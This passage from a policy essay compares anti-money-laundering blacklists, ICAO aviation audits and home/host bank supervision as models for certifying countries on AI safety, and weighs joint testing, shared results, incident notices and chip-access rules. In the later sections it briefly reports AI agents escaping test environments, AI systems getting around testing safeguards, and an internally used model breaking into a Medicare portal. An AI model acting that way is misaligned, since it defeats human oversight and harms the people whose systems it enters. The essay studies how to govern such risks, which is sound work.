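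The task force counted these successes itself, and it has an interest in showing that its lists work. The field experiment with anonymous companies is more independent, and it found that firms in tax havens threatened with blacklists did better than firms in rich countries. But neither the counts nor the experiment shows that less dirty money is moving. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial flows, not crime.

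There are also signs that pressure leads countries to comply only on paper. eucrim's *MONEYVAL* reports that members of MONEYVAL, the European regional body that works with the task force, had received 193 upgrades in technical compliance by 2024. Those upgrades concern laws and institutions. According to a 2025 study cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies.

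The rules for cryptocurrency firms are a useful comparison for AI because they also had to cover a new technology. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026) reports that more jurisdictions have assessed the risks of these firms, but that they still have difficulty using the assessments effectively. According to FATF, states that ban the firms still struggle to find and punish illegal ones. An AI regulator could similarly collect risk assessments that nobody acts on.

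The fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and listing is also associated with less development aid and fewer links to foreign banks. An importer in a listed country may pay more for every transfer even if it has done nothing wrong. *Codifying Financial Subordination* (2027), a paper scheduled for a January conference, argues that these rules, together with Basel III and international accounting standards, isolate poorer economies while benefiting some people within them. The task force has partly addressed the effect on poorer countries. Since October 2024, it has put the least developed countries under active review only if they pose a significant risk.

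Powerful states can ignore some of the task force's recommendations without serious consequences. The United States has never been on the grey list, although it has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners to the federal government. Foreign banks could hardly stop dealing in dollars even if the task force listed the United States.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how its 193 member states oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. It publishes the results and can flag a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground airlines. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how national regulators enforce ICAO's standards. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators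 itself. If a country fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States, although existing flights can usually continue under closer inspection.

The assessment covers the country's regulator, so even a well-run airline loses the chance to expand if its home regulator is weak. This gives the airline a reason to lobby for a stronger regulator, whereas banks usually lobby against strict enforcement.

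Three countries that failed the American assessment recovered at very different speeds:

| Country | Failed | Restored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 28 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | More than nine years |

India's airlines wanted more American routes, and its government moved to hire more flight inspectors. Thailand had less to lose, because its national airline had given up its last American route shortly before the country failed the safety assessment. This fits the idea that losing market access motivates a government only if its firms want that market. But Mexico took twice as long as India to pass again, despite its airlines' heavy traffic with the United States, and three cases are too few to settle the matter.

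There seems to be little direct evidence that the audits or the American restrictions have prevented accidents. Flying has become much safer over several decades, but better aircraft and training would have made it safer anyway. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

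### How home and host bank regulators share the work

A host regulator sees only the part of an international bank that operates in its country. The home regulator is therefore supposed to supervise the whole group, including foreign branches and subsidiaries, and to share what it learns. A large bank's regulators meet in a group called a supervisory college.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International showed what can happen when no regulator supervises a whole banking group. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management was in London. Regulators closed it in 1991 after finding massive fraud. The following year, the Basel Committee agreed that every international bank should have a home regulator capable of supervising the whole group, and that a host country could restrict or refuse a bank that had none.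 American law has a similar test for foreign banks that want to open a branch.

Relying on the home regulator can still go badly wrong for the host country. British and Dutch savers put billions into online accounts at an Icelandic bank that Iceland's regulator was mainly responsible for supervising. When the bank failed in 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance could not cover the losses, and the British and Dutch governments had to compensate the savers.

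Small hosts are in a weaker position than Britain. A foreign bank might hold 30% of the deposits in an African country, while its business there makes up 0.5% of the group. If that business failed, it would be a national disaster for the host, but the home regulator would barely notice, so it has little reason to warn the host about early signs of trouble.

### Money and training

Training can work quickly when a government wants the result. After a 2016 audit raised a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO brought in technical experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. France, Britain and Singapore hosted training courses. Trager and colleagues report that ICAO later declared the concern resolved. This was ICAO's own judgement, but the problem was specific and ICAO could check it again.

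By contrast, technical help with Tanzania's 1991 banking law did not get the law enforced. These two cases suggest that money and training help when a regulator lacks skills but has a reason to use them, and do little when powerful people benefit from weak supervision.

The task force has only recently begun to study what low-capacity countries need to build effective systems. AI developers can hire away anyone a regulator trains, so a fund that pays testers' salaries for several years may achieve more than a series of workshops.

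### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues want to combine these devices in an International AI Organization, which would certify countries instead of firms or models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation agrees on minimum standards with national regulators.
2. It checks whether each country has put them into law and is able to enforce them.
3. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips and advanced models.
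4. To keep its own certificate, a state may have to write these trade restrictions into its law.

The last step is meant to solve the familiar problem that each government hopes another will punish an offending country, because doing so usually takes political effort. If the ban is already law, it takes effect automatically, and a government that wants to keep trading has to make the effort to change the law.

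The standards could require licences for anyone training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, for larger AI firms, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to keep records accounting for their chips and refuse unlicensed customers. Malaysia lacked such records in November 2026, so it would have failed to meet the record-keeping requirement.

A poor state such as Ghana or Peru would not need to pay for its own technical agency. The organisation would examine local firms at the state's request, and the state would impose any penalties. But a minister could still ignore the findings to protect a local firm, and the organisation would have to withdraw the certificate if that happened.

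The import ban would also put little pressure on most non-frontier states, because they sell few AI products abroad. It would be hard to enforce, since a customs officer can't tell which model was used to design a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Losing access to chips and models would be a much stronger threat to most importing states.

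The proposal's biggest weakness is that it leaves oversight of the most advanced developers to their own governments, because international inspectors who learn how a leading model works could leak its secrets. Trager and colleagues expect those governments to withhold some information even when sharing it would help the public. The organisation would therefore know least about the most important developers. If an important market left the regime, others might follow.

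*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more intrusive body, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectors. It would audit compliance, and its auditors might eventually run tests inside data centres. This would close the gap in knowledge, but the frontier powers would have to accept the intrusion that the earlier proposal tries to spare them.

### What has come of the proposal

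Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain hosted a summit in November 2023, but three years later no such organisation exists. The international network of government testing centres does not certify anyone. The American chip rule resembles the export half of the plan, except that the United States decides alone and AI safety is not the rule's aim.

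Political interest has grown since AI agents escaped from their test environments this summer. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the leaders also want shared incident reporting.

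A call for inspections does not commit anyone to them. There is perhaps a 10% chance that an international body will be certifying countries for AI safety by the end of 2029. The chance is low because the plan needs both the United States and China, and each would have to trust inspections that the other could influence. A smaller group of countries could start sooner, but it would have fewer benefits to offer countries that comply or withhold from those that don't.

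### What states could do without a new organisation

Four smaller steps borrow from the same regimes:

| Step | Who would pay | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Test models jointly | Participating states, or developers through a fee | Developers, unless a law gives testers access |
| Accept one another's test results | Developers that want a certificate | Any state that distrusts the tester |
| Notify host states of incidents | Developers and home regulators, in staff time | Home governments that cite secrecy |
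| Tie market or chip access to inspections | Exporters through lost sales, host states through inspections | Frontier powers, and hosts with other suppliers |

**Joint testing** would let states share the cost of scarce experts. A team of 40 testers at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year. Split among 20 states, that is $500,000 each, which would pay for only two testers if a state hired its own. Kenya could contribute test questions in Swahili that a team in London might not think of. A developer would also find it harder to ignore 20 markets than one.

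*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) predicts that a small group of like-minded states would be fast and expert but lack legitimacy elsewhere. A group as broad as the ISO/IEC committee on AI, which typically revises its standards only every five years, would have more legitimacy but less speed and expertise. Joint tests could start in a small group, as long as the states that rely on the results can see the methods and add their own test cases.

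**Shared test results** would save a host regulator from repeating tests it can't afford. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certificates from accredited third parties, building on existing networks through which countries recognise one another's certificates. It argues that certified systems would get into foreign markets more easily and that certification would give regulators political cover. But a government that only wants to look strict could use that cover to avoid inspecting anything itself. Developers might also shop around for the most lenient auditor, so someone would have to retest a sample of certified models and publish the failures.

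**Incident notices** would probably need the fewest resources of the four. A home regulator that learns of a serious incident would pass the report to every affected state within, say, 72 hours. In the Medicare case, Australia could then have heard from an American authority, not just from OpenAI. This would work only if developers had to report incidents to their home regulator, including those involving models they use internally, such as the one that broke into the portal. For a similar reason, banking regulators decided that the home regulator must supervise the whole banking group. A host state with a valuable market could follow the Basel Committee's 1992 rule and refuse developers whose home government doesn't supervise them this way. A small state could probably do so only together with others.

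**Tying chip access to inspections** is the strongest incentive, because host states badly want chips. But it works only if honest inspections improve a state's access, and Singapore's own investigation did not keep it off the American list of risky countries. The US government could publish what a host state must show, for example that it can trace 95% of a random sample of chips to a named customer, and relax the licence requirement for any state that passes. That would leave it less free to reward allies such as the UAE, so it may refuse.

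Any of these steps would also need a way to judge states by results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades AI governance in five tiers. A dedicated body and one supporting arrangement, such as mandatory internal rules, are enough for the middle tier. Its criteria for standards give credit for published national standards, even if they are identical to international ones. The top tier comes closer to measuring results because it requires that someone has acted on inspectors' recommendations.

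A second rating on the task force's model could use facts that outsiders can check. Assessors might rerun the safety tests of 20 registered hospital systems and count how many results they can reproduce. They could also count how many serious incidents the regulator learned about from firms before journalists reported them. A country that scores poorly should first get help and a deadline, and any loss of access should be limited to the firms or data centres at fault. Otherwise a clinic that depends on a foreign diagnostic model could lose it because a ministry failed to inspect another organisation.
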